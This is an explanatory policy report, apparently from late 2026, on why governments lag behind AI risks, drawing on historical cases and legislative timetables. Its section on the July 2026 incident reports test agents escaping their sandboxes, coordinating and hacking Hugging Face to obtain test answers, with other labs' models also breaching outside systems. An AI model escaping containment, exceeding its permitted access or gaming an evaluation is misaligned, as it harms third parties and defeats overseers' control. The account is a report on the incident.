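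The economist Anthony Downs gave a different reason in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), an essay on what he called the issue-attention cycle. He described five stages:

1. Experts know about a problem, but the public pays little attention.
2. A dramatic event alarms people, and they are confident that society can solve the problem.
3. They learn what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up.
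4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, frightened or bored, and another issue takes over.
5. The problem gets only occasional attention, though agencies and programmes created at the peak may carry on working.

Downs thought public interest in a problem would fade fastest when most people did not suffer from it, when its causes also benefited many people or a powerful few, and when it stopped being exciting. Dangerous frontier models meet the first two conditions, because few Americans have suffered from one and many use AI or own shares in companies that sell it. Public interest after the break-ins of July and the warnings of September 2026 could therefore be short-lived.

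Pew's figures fit Downs's theory less well. Among Americans aged 30 and over, concern rose mainly between 2021 and 2023 and then stayed high, while among younger adults it kept rising. But Downs was writing about attention, and people can stay worried about something for years while rarely thinking about it. If he was right, a government that doesn't want strong AI rules can wait for public attention to fade, so one that does want them has to pass them before then.

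### AI in the November elections

Data centers are the exception to most of this. Residents can see and hear them, and they blame them for higher electricity bills. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on restricting data centers. They sided against the industry on all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. The measures included bans, temporary halts, limits on energy use and advisory votes. Ohio alone had 21 of the measures, so the votes were less widespread than the total suggests, but opposition is national. In ABC's poll, 72 percent of adults, and 58 percent of Republicans, opposed a new data center in their own community.

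Democrats used this against Republicans in some of the largest races. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted after a campaign that emphasized Husted's vote for data center tax breaks. Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had said the state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but as opposition to data centers grew, he announced that Texas would stop issuing new permits for them. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called it a pause "in name only" and won the election.

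Jobs were part of the same argument. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centers stood for voters' fear "about being replaced by AI". Child safety is another AI issue that parents can see at home, so it is much easier to put in a campaign advertisement than losing control of a frontier model. The Cato Institute lists limits on children's use of chatbots among the measures that could win bipartisan support in the new Congress.

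### Did AI win or lose anyone a seat?

The groups that spent money on AI policy had mixed results. Leading the Future, the industry-backed network, helped defeat Alex Bores in June. In the general election, most of the candidates it backed in competitive races lost, while dozens of others it backed won races they were already expected to win, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. Its Republican arm and a related group spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, who lost a Senate race in South Carolina, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

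Public First, its Anthropic-funded rival, did better with Democrats than with Republicans. In March it had spent more than $1.6 million to help Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina congresswoman, survive a primary challenge from the left, as Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. Guardrails Alliance, a smaller group critical of AI companies, spent more than $1 million against each of two candidates, and both lost.

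These records are better evidence of the groups' choices than of voters' views. The losing candidates Leading the Future backed were mostly Republicans, in a terrible year for Republicans. The two big networks had also largely withdrawn by the autumn. They spent $50.7 million on primaries, but only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested general-election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarized in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Even in 2025, Leading the Future's first advertisement for a Texas Republican praised "American technology investment" without mentioning AI directly, which suggests that the group did not think AI was popular.

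Analysts disagree about whether AI affected how people voted in the 2026 midterm elections. Aidan Yao of the Amundi Investment Institute told Reuters that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump. Miller and her colleagues described the result as a warning to politicians who side with the AI industry. But CBS News' *Exit polls show how Democrats won in the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) called the election a referendum on Trump, citing the cost of living, tariffs and the war with Iran. The Cato Institute, which favours light regulation, thinks AI was on many voters' minds but decided few votes.

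The exit polls mostly support the more cautious view. Most voters who opposed a local data center backed Democrats, but that doesn't show the issue changed their votes, since Democrats were already more hostile to data centers. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans also opposed having one nearby, yet they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. AI may have tipped a close race or two, but it is very unlikely to have produced the Democrats' large victory.

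But politicians can respond to an issue without proof that it wins elections. Abbott changed his policy months before anyone voted, and after the elections Democrats in Congress promised hearings and subpoenas for technology companies. So public concern can move governments when the harm is visible and local and voters know whom to blame. So far it has mostly influenced where governments let companies build data centers. A town that bans a data center doesn't learn what the models inside would have been able to do, and the company can build in another state or abroad.

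## Why did governments respond late to earlier technologies, and is AI harder to keep up with?

The US government took 51 years to limit lead in petrol after a chemist first warned it of the danger, and Britain took 33 years to pass its first asbestos rules. Governments have responded to AI sooner, but AI changes much faster than petrol or asbestos did, so a model can improve many times over before a newly signed law takes effect.

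Much of the evidence on earlier delays comes from *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of case studies that the European Environment Agency published in 2001 and extended in 2013.

### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s General Motors had a powerful new engine that "knocked" because the fuel ignited too early. Thomas Midgley, a chemist at the company, found that adding tetraethyl lead to the petrol stopped the knocking. Lead was a known poison, and in 1922 a chemistry professor, Mansfield Clark, warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang in the air of busy streets. The Surgeon General, who ran the service, asked the company whether it had considered this. According to Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, Midgley answered that the company had considered it very seriously but had no experimental data.

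In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died of lead poisoning within days, and another 35 had severe symptoms. The Surgeon General called a conference on leaded petrol, held in Washington in May 1925, that lasted less than seven hours. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the government noticed. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation, which made the lead additive, called it an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in some experiments.

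Ethyl suspended sales while a government committee spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. The committee found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might still reveal harm and said that research must continue. The Public Health Service never did that research. For the next 40 years, the companies that profited from leaded petrol paid for the research on it. Their leading expert, Robert Kehoe, found lead in workers who did not handle the additive and in Mexican farmers, and concluded that such amounts were natural and harmless. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson showed that people carried hundreds of times more lead than their pre-industrial ancestors, which meant that the people Kehoe had used as a natural baseline were contaminated too.

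The Environmental Protection Agency ordered a gradual reduction of lead in gasoline in December 1973. A court threw the rule out as arbitrary, but a higher court restored it in 1976, reasoning that the Clean Air Act allowed regulators to act before harm occurred. In 1979 Herbert Needleman published a study of lead in the milk teeth of more than 2,000 children that linked it to lower intelligence. The United States completed the phase-out in 1995. The average American child had 13.7 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in 1976 and 2.0 in 2000.

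Needleman took part in this dispute, and the industry attacked him personally, so his history is not neutral. But the 1926 committee's warning supports his main point, that the government knew what research it needed and left it to the industry. Better health evidence was only part of the reason leaded petrol ended. General Motors, the biggest carmaker, needed catalytic converters to meet other pollution rules, and lead ruins them, so the company had its own reason to want lead gone.

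One official's public statement in this case also differed from his private view. Emery Hayhurst, who worked for Ohio's health department and was also a paid consultant to Ethyl, told the 1925 conference that leaded petrol was safe. A week earlier he had written privately that he agreed with a colleague who wanted to keep lead away from the public, but feared that progress could not continue under such restrictions "if we are to survive among the nations".

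### Asbestos

In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first female factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust had injured workers' lungs. A government medical inspector had looked at the dust under a microscope and found sharp, glass-like particles. The chief inspector's annual report, which politicians received, included her findings, but nobody followed them up. In 1906 a London doctor told a government inquiry about a patient who said his nine workmates in the same room had all died at around the age of 30. The inquiry did not check the story. The doctor thought the disease had become less likely because factories had since reduced the dust.

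In 1930, two government inspectors proved that asbestos workers were developing asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. They found the disease in a quarter of the 363 workers they studied. It affected 66 percent of those who had worked with asbestos for 20 years or more and none of those with less than four years. Britain introduced the world's first asbestos dust rules the next year, but they covered only parts of the manufacturing process, which left out insulation installers. The government brought just two prosecutions under the rules between 1931 and 1968.

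Evidence that asbestos caused cancer took longer to emerge. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that workers with at least 20 years' exposure at one factory had ten times the expected rate of lung cancer. The company's directors had tried to stop him publishing. In 1960 doctors in South Africa reported 47 cases of mesothelioma, a rare cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. They traced all but two to asbestos, and some of the victims had only played on waste dumps as children. Britain tightened its rules in 1969, tightened them again in the 1980s after a television documentary about a dying worker, and banned asbestos in 1999.

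Governments responded late to asbestos in large part because its diseases took decades to appear. Lung cancer usually appeared 20 to 25 years after exposure, and mesothelioma after about 40. In *Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg describe a "latency lacuna" in which the industry could attribute deaths to old conditions, because factories had reduced their dust by the time a study was finished. Nobody could disprove this without waiting another 20 years, when the industry could make the same argument again.

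Asbestos also saved lives, by slowing fires and improving brakes. *The Lancet*, a medical journal, argued in 1967 that banning it in all circumstances would be "ludicrous". But a 1999 study for Greenpeace Netherlands estimated that the Dutch government would have spared about 34,000 people by banning asbestos in 1965, when experts already accepted the evidence linking it to mesothelioma, instead of in 1993.

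The historian Peter Bartrip defends the early inspectors in *Too little too late*. He points out that references to the danger before the 1920s were isolated and that it is hard to say when the hazard became clear. If it became clear in the mid-1920s, the 1931 rules came fairly quickly. I think he has a good case about the period before 1931, but it doesn't excuse the next four decades, when the government had the evidence and the rules and hardly used them.

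### The ozone layer

Midgley also invented chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. Each chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules, and ozone blocks most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

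The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and the European Community agreed a voluntary limit on production the following year, according to the chronology in *Ozone and CFC's*. The chemical industry lobbied for a decade against further rules. In May 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone above Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, just before research flights over Antarctica confirmed that chlorine from CFCs was causing the thinning.

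Governments could move this quickly because of earlier preparation. The Option Space points out that the UN's environment programme had been working on a treaty for years, and that the chemical company DuPont switched from opposing regulation to supporting it because it had developed substitutes it could sell at a profit. The treaty was also easy to tighten. It first required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, and later meetings turned this into a full phase-out.

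People disagree about whether the response to ozone depletion was late. IGSD's *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* calls it an immediate global response to the 1974 warning, while Mégie (2006) emphasizes the gap between the concern of the early 1970s and the international rules of the mid-1980s. The response was quicker than the response to lead or asbestos. But Farman, in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, credited "good fortune rather than good judgement", and the timing of DuPont's substitutes suggests that he was at least partly right.

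| | Leaded petrol (US) | Asbestos (Britain) | CFCs (worldwide) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First credible warning | 1922 | 1898 | 1974 |
| Decisive evidence | 1965 to 1979 | 1930 for asbestosis, 1955 to 1960 for cancer | 1985 |
| First binding rule | 1973 | 1931 | 1978 in the US, 1987 by treaty |
| Ban or phase-out | 1995 | 1999 | 1996 in rich countries |
| Warning to first rule | 51 years | 33 years | 4 years in the US, 13 by treaty |
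| Warning to ban or phase-out | 73 years | 101 years | 22 years |

### Thalidomide and Asilomar

Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist, joined the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 1960. One of her first tasks was to review thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany and Britain, where many pregnant women took it for nausea. Under the law at the time, the manufacturer could start selling the drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Kelsey thought the safety evidence was poor and repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. The company contacted her and her superiors about 50 times to complain or press for approval.

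Early in 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about nerve damage in patients, and asked the company to show that the drug was safe in pregnancy. That November, doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe limb defects in newborns. The drug harmed roughly 10,000 babies worldwide. The FDA knew of 17 in the United States, where the company had handed out samples to doctors.

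Kelsey hadn't known that thalidomide caused birth defects, but she didn't need to, because the company had to satisfy her that its drug was safe. In 1925, by contrast, the health scientists had to prove that leaded petrol was dangerous. Congress had given the FDA the power to require evidence of safety only in 1938, after a medicine made with a toxic solvent killed more than 100 people. No American official has a similar power over AI, because the review that Trump set up in June 2026 is voluntary.

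Biologists restrained themselves in the 1970s without waiting for a law. They had just learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, and some feared that an altered bacterium could escape and spread disease. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to suspend certain experiments, and they appear to have complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work with safeguards matched to the risk, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, made similar rules a condition of its grants. It relaxed the rules within a few years, as evidence grew that the risks were smaller than biologists had feared.

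The biologists' 1974 pause worked because they mostly knew one another, depended on the same funder, and had almost nothing to sell yet. AI is similar in that only a few companies build frontier models. After Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Sam Altman and Elon Musk said within hours that they agreed, The Straits Times reported. But the biologists lost some months of work by pausing, while an AI company that pauses can lose customers and investors to one that doesn't. Musk and Altman would also need to trust each other, and they have been fighting in court for years.

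### What famous failures leave out

Anyone who studies only disasters will find ignored warnings in most of them. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) describes the cases in its first volume as a selection of hazards and does not claim that they are a random sample of everything people have warned about. A fair test of warnings would also include those that turned out to be wrong and dangers that officials dealt with so early that hardly anyone remembers them.

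Hindsight makes the right warning easy to pick out. A minister who read Deane's 1898 report would have had to choose among the four dusty trades it named and many other complaints from factories that year. Hindsight also affects how we judge Kelsey, who is famous because thalidomide turned out to be terrible. An official who delayed a harmless and useful drug for a year would have looked just as careful at the time, but the delay would have harmed patients who needed it.

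These cases can help show what goes wrong after a warning that deserves an investigation. The investigation may be too short, the industry may pay for it, or nobody may enforce the rules that follow. The cases can't show how often governments should believe a warning.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The British academic David Collingridge described a more general reason for delay in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, governments can change its course fairly easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive.

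Leaded petrol is a good example of the half of the dilemma in which a technology is hard to change once it is widely used. In the early 1920s, American refiners could have blended petrol with alcohol, as some other countries did. By the mid-1930s, at least 70 percent of American petrol contained lead, and carmakers later designed engines that relied on it. After the 1973 rule, the United States took another 22 years to phase out leaded petrol, partly because old cars stayed on the road.

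These cases fit the other half of the dilemma less well, because some people did foresee the harm. In 1925 Henderson described what would happen, and Deane wrote about asbestos when the industry was about 20 years old. They lacked proof strong enough to outweigh the benefits, and they had no power to make the industry look for it. Governments that take the dilemma too literally may excuse themselves for not knowing things they could have found out.

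Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that are easy to correct if they turn out badly. Closed AI models meet this test. They are much easier to remove than asbestos in school walls, as the withdrawal of Fable 5 showed. Open models are harder to correct because people keep their copies. Closed models will also become harder to withdraw as hospitals, banks and armies come to rely on them, just as carmakers came to rely on lead.

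### How far AI moves while a law waits

Governments have responded to AI quite quickly when the response is measured in years. In May 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and company leaders, including Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. EU duties for frontier developers took effect 27 months later, and California's law 32 months later. A few scientists had warned of uncontrollable machines by the 1960s, and counting from then would make the response much slower, but there was no product to regulate at the time.

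AI looks harder to keep up with if the comparison includes how quickly the technology changes. Leaded petrol was much the same product in 1973 as in 1925, so delay prolonged a known harm. But AI models improve while lawmakers are still debating them.

The evaluator METR measures AI capability by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months on METR's tasks, most of which involve software. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

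During a delay, the time horizon grows by a factor of 2 raised to the power of the delay divided by the doubling time. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, a little over 12 months later. In that time, the time horizon would double 3.4 times, growing about elevenfold. The table also shows a slower doubling time of seven months, the trend for 2019 to 2025 in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). All the figures assume that the trend holds for the whole period.

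| Delay | Length | Growth if the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act, from signing to effect | 12.4 months | 11 times | 3.4 times |
| Illinois's yearly audits, from signing in July 2026 to January 2028 | About 17.5 months | 29 times | 5.7 times |
| EU rules for high-risk uses, from the original date to the new one | 16 months | 22 times | 4.9 times |

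On the faster trend, a time horizon of 27 hours in November 2026 would grow to about 350 hours by January 2028. The first models that Illinois's auditors examine could therefore handle software projects that would take a skilled person two months. When the law was signed, the best public models could handle at most a few days' work.

Some critics think METR's trend overstates what models can do in practice. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work is far messier than METR's tasks, and that reliable performance inside OpenAI improved much more slowly between June and October than popular forecasts predicted. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*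 found the speed-up concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers.

The critics are right about how much models can do, but somewhat less right about how fast they are improving. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete its internal research tasks without help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, still far below what a 27-hour time horizon would suggest. But in October the agents also completed 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks, a higher rate than they had reached in March on tasks half as long. The length of task they could complete at March's 23 percent success rate had therefore more than doubled in seven months. For ordinary research work, the table's right-hand column may be the better guide, and it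 still shows models changing a lot before the rules apply.

The trend could also speed up. The Indian Express reported that METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck at Anthropic, and that staff using the company's best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. People are poor judges of their own productivity, so the true figure may be much lower. But the estimate was double what staff had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

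An elevenfold longer time horizon doesn't make a model eleven times as dangerous or a law eleven times as outdated. New York's requirement to report incidents within 72 hours would work as well for a 2028 model as for a 2025 one, but rules that depend on what models can do go out of date much faster. A law that required developers to test whether a model could complete a one-hour hacking task would have been demanding in early 2025 and nearly useless by late 2026. This reverses the asbestos industry's latency lacuna. Asbestos makers could say that conditions had improved since the latest study, whereas a reassuring AI test may describe a model that a stronger one has already replaced.

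### The EU's timetable

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The first draft focused on how people use AI and left out general-purpose models. The New Atlantis' *How the State Built This AI Moment* attributes this partly to lobbying by large technology companies. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while legislators were still negotiating, and they added rules for the models behind it. The act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

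The act applies in stages:

- On 2 February 2025 the EU banned eight practices, including social scoring and the use of AI to read workers' emotions.
- On 2 August 2025 developers of general-purpose models took on duties such as documenting their models, with extra duties for models with systemic risk.
- On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine those developers.
- On 2 December 2026 a ninth ban began, on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent or of children.
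- On 2 August 2027 the duties will extend to general-purpose models that were already on the market before August 2025.
- On 2 December 2027 rules will begin for high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. The original date was 2 August 2026.
- On 2 August 2028 rules will begin for AI built into products such as toys and medical devices, a year later than first planned.

The EU made the last two changes, and added the ninth ban, through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were due to start. Pala (2026), in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*, reported that companies and member states had worried that neither businesses nor regulators were ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the official reasons: technical standards were late, and member states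 had been slow to set up their national authorities. Raposo (2026), who thinks the AI Act regulates too much, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that Brussels bought time without fixing the act.

Europe is mostly not retreating from AI safety on frontier models, though people often cite the postponement as evidence that it is. The dates for the rules on systemic risk did not change, and the Omnibus gave the AI Office new powers over some systems built on general-purpose models. These powers include inspections and penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day a breach continues, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

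The EU can legislate faster when it wants to. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025 and it was in force eight months later, while the original act took more than three years. Amending a few dates is easier than writing a law from scratch, but governments also choose some of their delays. An essay in *The New Atlantis* calls the idea that law lags behind technology a myth, since governments have spent years funding AI and encouraging people to use it. "Myth" is too strong when models improve this quickly, but the essay is right that some officials wanted AI to move faster than the rules.

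### Congress

When Congress returned from its summer break on 14 September 2026, six days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, the House had four working days left before its members went home to campaign. The Straits Times reports that responsibility for AI was split among committees because AI affects national security, jobs, energy and consumer protection. Each committee can claim part of a bill and delay it, and none can easily write a complete bill alone.

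Both parties were also divided internally. Among Republicans, Anna Paulina Luna of Florida wanted a special session on AI, which Speaker Johnson opposed. On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced systems, while some Democrats preferred stricter reviews or mandatory reports. One House bill would require developers to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut off their most powerful systems. Ted Lieu, a Democratic sponsor, said that if humans couldn't turn off a rogue AI they might as well go to an island and "wait for the apocalypse". The bill had support from both parties but was not close to passing.

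The fight over state laws makes agreement harder. In 2025 the House voted to stop states enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Many technology companies and Republicans want one national law that replaces the states' rules. Many Democrats, and some Republicans, refuse to give up the state laws unless the national one is at least as strong. A bill on frontier models therefore has to settle both how dangerous they are and who gets to regulate them, and a legislator who agrees with the bill about the danger can still vote against it because of who it puts in charge.

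Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. If a new law then took a year to pass and gave developers another year to prepare, as New York's did, it would take effect around the start of 2029. By then, on METR's faster trend, the time horizon would have doubled about seven times since November 2026, growing more than a hundredfold.

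## Why did the AI security incidents of 2026 not bring emergency action?

Governments sometimes drop their usual procedures after an accident. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. OpenAI later called this a "warning shot", an event short of catastrophe that shows a larger danger is real. By early December, Congress had passed no law in response, and no government had publicly used emergency powers. The break-in hurt nobody and people disagreed about what it meant, so it put little pressure on a president who already opposed regulation.

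### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit flaws in software. To see their full ability, it ran them without the safeguards it puts on its products. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves in closed computing environments with no direct internet access.

The agents escaped by exploiting flaws in software that these environments shared. Covino and colleagues dated the escape to around 9 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates it a day earlier and adds that agents had first reached the internet on 26 May. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp how serious it was. OpenAI rebuilt the shared software, and by 8 July agents were online again.

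The agents were looking for answers to the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves. Some agents worked out that Hugging Face might hold solutions, and they got into its systems on 11 July. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards* cites an independent review by METR and Redwood Research, which found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. Some agents refused to join in, and one called the others' conduct "clearly unethical". The attack was pointless, because most of the agents already had a correct answer and wrongly believed that OpenAI's marking would check how they had found it.

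Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had reached internal data and credentials, and that the company had told law enforcement. Hugging Face did not yet know whose model was responsible. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July. OpenAI connected it to the intrusion the next day, and on 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the attackers were its models.

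Other developers then found similar cases. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during tests. It had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

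Three House Democrats asked five developers for a complete list of such intrusions by 2 October. According to Cumhuriyet's *ABD, yapay zeka şirketlerinden yetkisiz sistem ihlallerini talep etti*, their letter said AI agents had also entered websites of the Commerce Department, the Education Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission without permission. The lawmakers said the intrusions would be serious cybercrimes if a person had committed them.

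### The official reaction

The White House said little about the OpenAI incident, and its monitoring led to no public order. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (Revell, 2026) reported that the White House was monitoring the incident. *AI Kill Switch* (Nairametrics, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that Trump's top technology adviser was also following it.

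In June, by contrast, officials had forced Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market about a day after hearing of a jailbreak that had not hurt anyone. One reason they did not take emergency action in July may be that they could not withdraw the internal model that did most of the damage, because it had never been on sale and OpenAI had already deactivated and encrypted it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part, was on sale. OpenAI later found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and controls that customers get, but in July officials would have had to take the company's word for that. OpenAI also voluntarily paused some training, so the government had less to order.

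On 23 July Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. It would make developers keep a way to shut off their most powerful systems and, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. The same month Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), it would create a senior AI security post in the Commerce Department and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

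The states went further than Washington. Alabama Public Radio's *Alabama subpoenas OpenAI over alleged data breach* (2026) reports that in August the attorneys general of 15 Republican states wrote to OpenAI, demanding that it halt such tests until it could show that it could run them in a controlled way. On 24 August Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, opened his own investigation and subpoenaed the company. He compared the break-in to a "lab leak". But the letter was not a court order, and Marshall's investigation relied on consumer protection law, which legislators wrote to deal with dishonest sellers.

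Seven weeks after OpenAI's announcement, senators also asked for information. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that on 10 September the Republican Josh Hawley began an investigation, and the Democrat Chris Van Hollen called on OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies what they needed to judge its models' risks.

### September

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September seems to have alarmed Congress more than the break-in had. Within days, dozens of members, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Several of Coxon's former colleagues backed his claim that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone. On 11 September, Speaker Johnson received a letter urging him to cancel the coming recess (Solender, 2026, *Mike Johnson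 urged to cancel House recess over AI warnings*).

Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown came the next day. Trump called the fears a hoax, while Schumer demanded a classified briefing.

On 15 September, ten House members, three of them Republicans, asked their leaders to take up AI legislation immediately. They cited the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and wrote that Congress "may not receive another warning shot". Johnson then cancelled that Thursday's votes, so the recess began a day early, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

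On 16 September, the Republican senator John Kennedy asked the Senate to advance a bill requiring a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States. He sought unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. Rand Paul, another Republican, objected. Paul said that Congress should understand the technology first, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead, but Kennedy refused because he thought another study would cause more delay (News, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026), published the same day, described the chance of action before the elections as essentially gone.

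The administration responded with the voluntary accord of 29 September. On 4 October Trump added a "Super Intelligence Force", a group of senior officials due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days (about 1 February 2027), according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, said that developers must tell the government when problems arise and that officials would not simply wait for companies to vouch for themselves. But MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that he opposed a general slowdown because rival countries would carry on.

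The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that day that Lieu wanted it passed before the new Congress began in January. On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final bill.

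### The smoke-filled room

Psychologists have a well-known explanation for why people do nothing when something may be wrong. In 1968 Bibb Latané and John Darley published an experiment in which male students at Columbia University filled in a questionnaire in a waiting room while smoke came in through a small vent in the wall. The researchers waited six minutes to see whether anyone would report it.

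| Who was in the room | How many reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 18 of 24 students (75 percent) |
| One student with two actors who ignored the smoke | 1 of 10 students (10 percent) |
| Three students, none of them actors | Someone in 3 of 8 groups (38 percent) |

The result for groups of three is the most surprising. If each student had acted as he would have alone, somebody would have reported the smoke in about 98 percent of the groups, because the chance of all three staying put was 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or under 2 percent. Students beside the actors coughed, rubbed their eyes and opened the window, but nine out of ten kept working. Those who did nothing said afterwards that they had decided the smoke wasn't from a fire. They took it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a "truth gas".

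Latané and Darley argued that each student looked at the others to judge whether the smoke was dangerous. Everyone was trying to look calm, so everyone saw calm faces and concluded that there was no emergency. In other experiments, they also found that when several people witness an emergency, each feels less responsible for dealing with it.

The July break-in was ambiguous, much like the smoke. It could be evidence that a developer had lost control of its models, or an elaborate case of cheating on a test, made possible by poor computer security. OpenAI's statements support both readings. Its July announcement described the models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal, and its August report warned of loss of control. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied.

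But some members of Congress had already voiced their fears about AI to one another. In April, before any of these incidents, a House subcommittee held a low-key discussion with AI executives and academics. Eli Crane, a Republican from Arizona, asked the panel whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, a Democrat from Florida, said he had no faith that Congress would put sensible safeguards in place, and imagined the house on fire ten years later (AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026)). Members who heard such remarks from both parties could hardly have thought they were alone in worrying.

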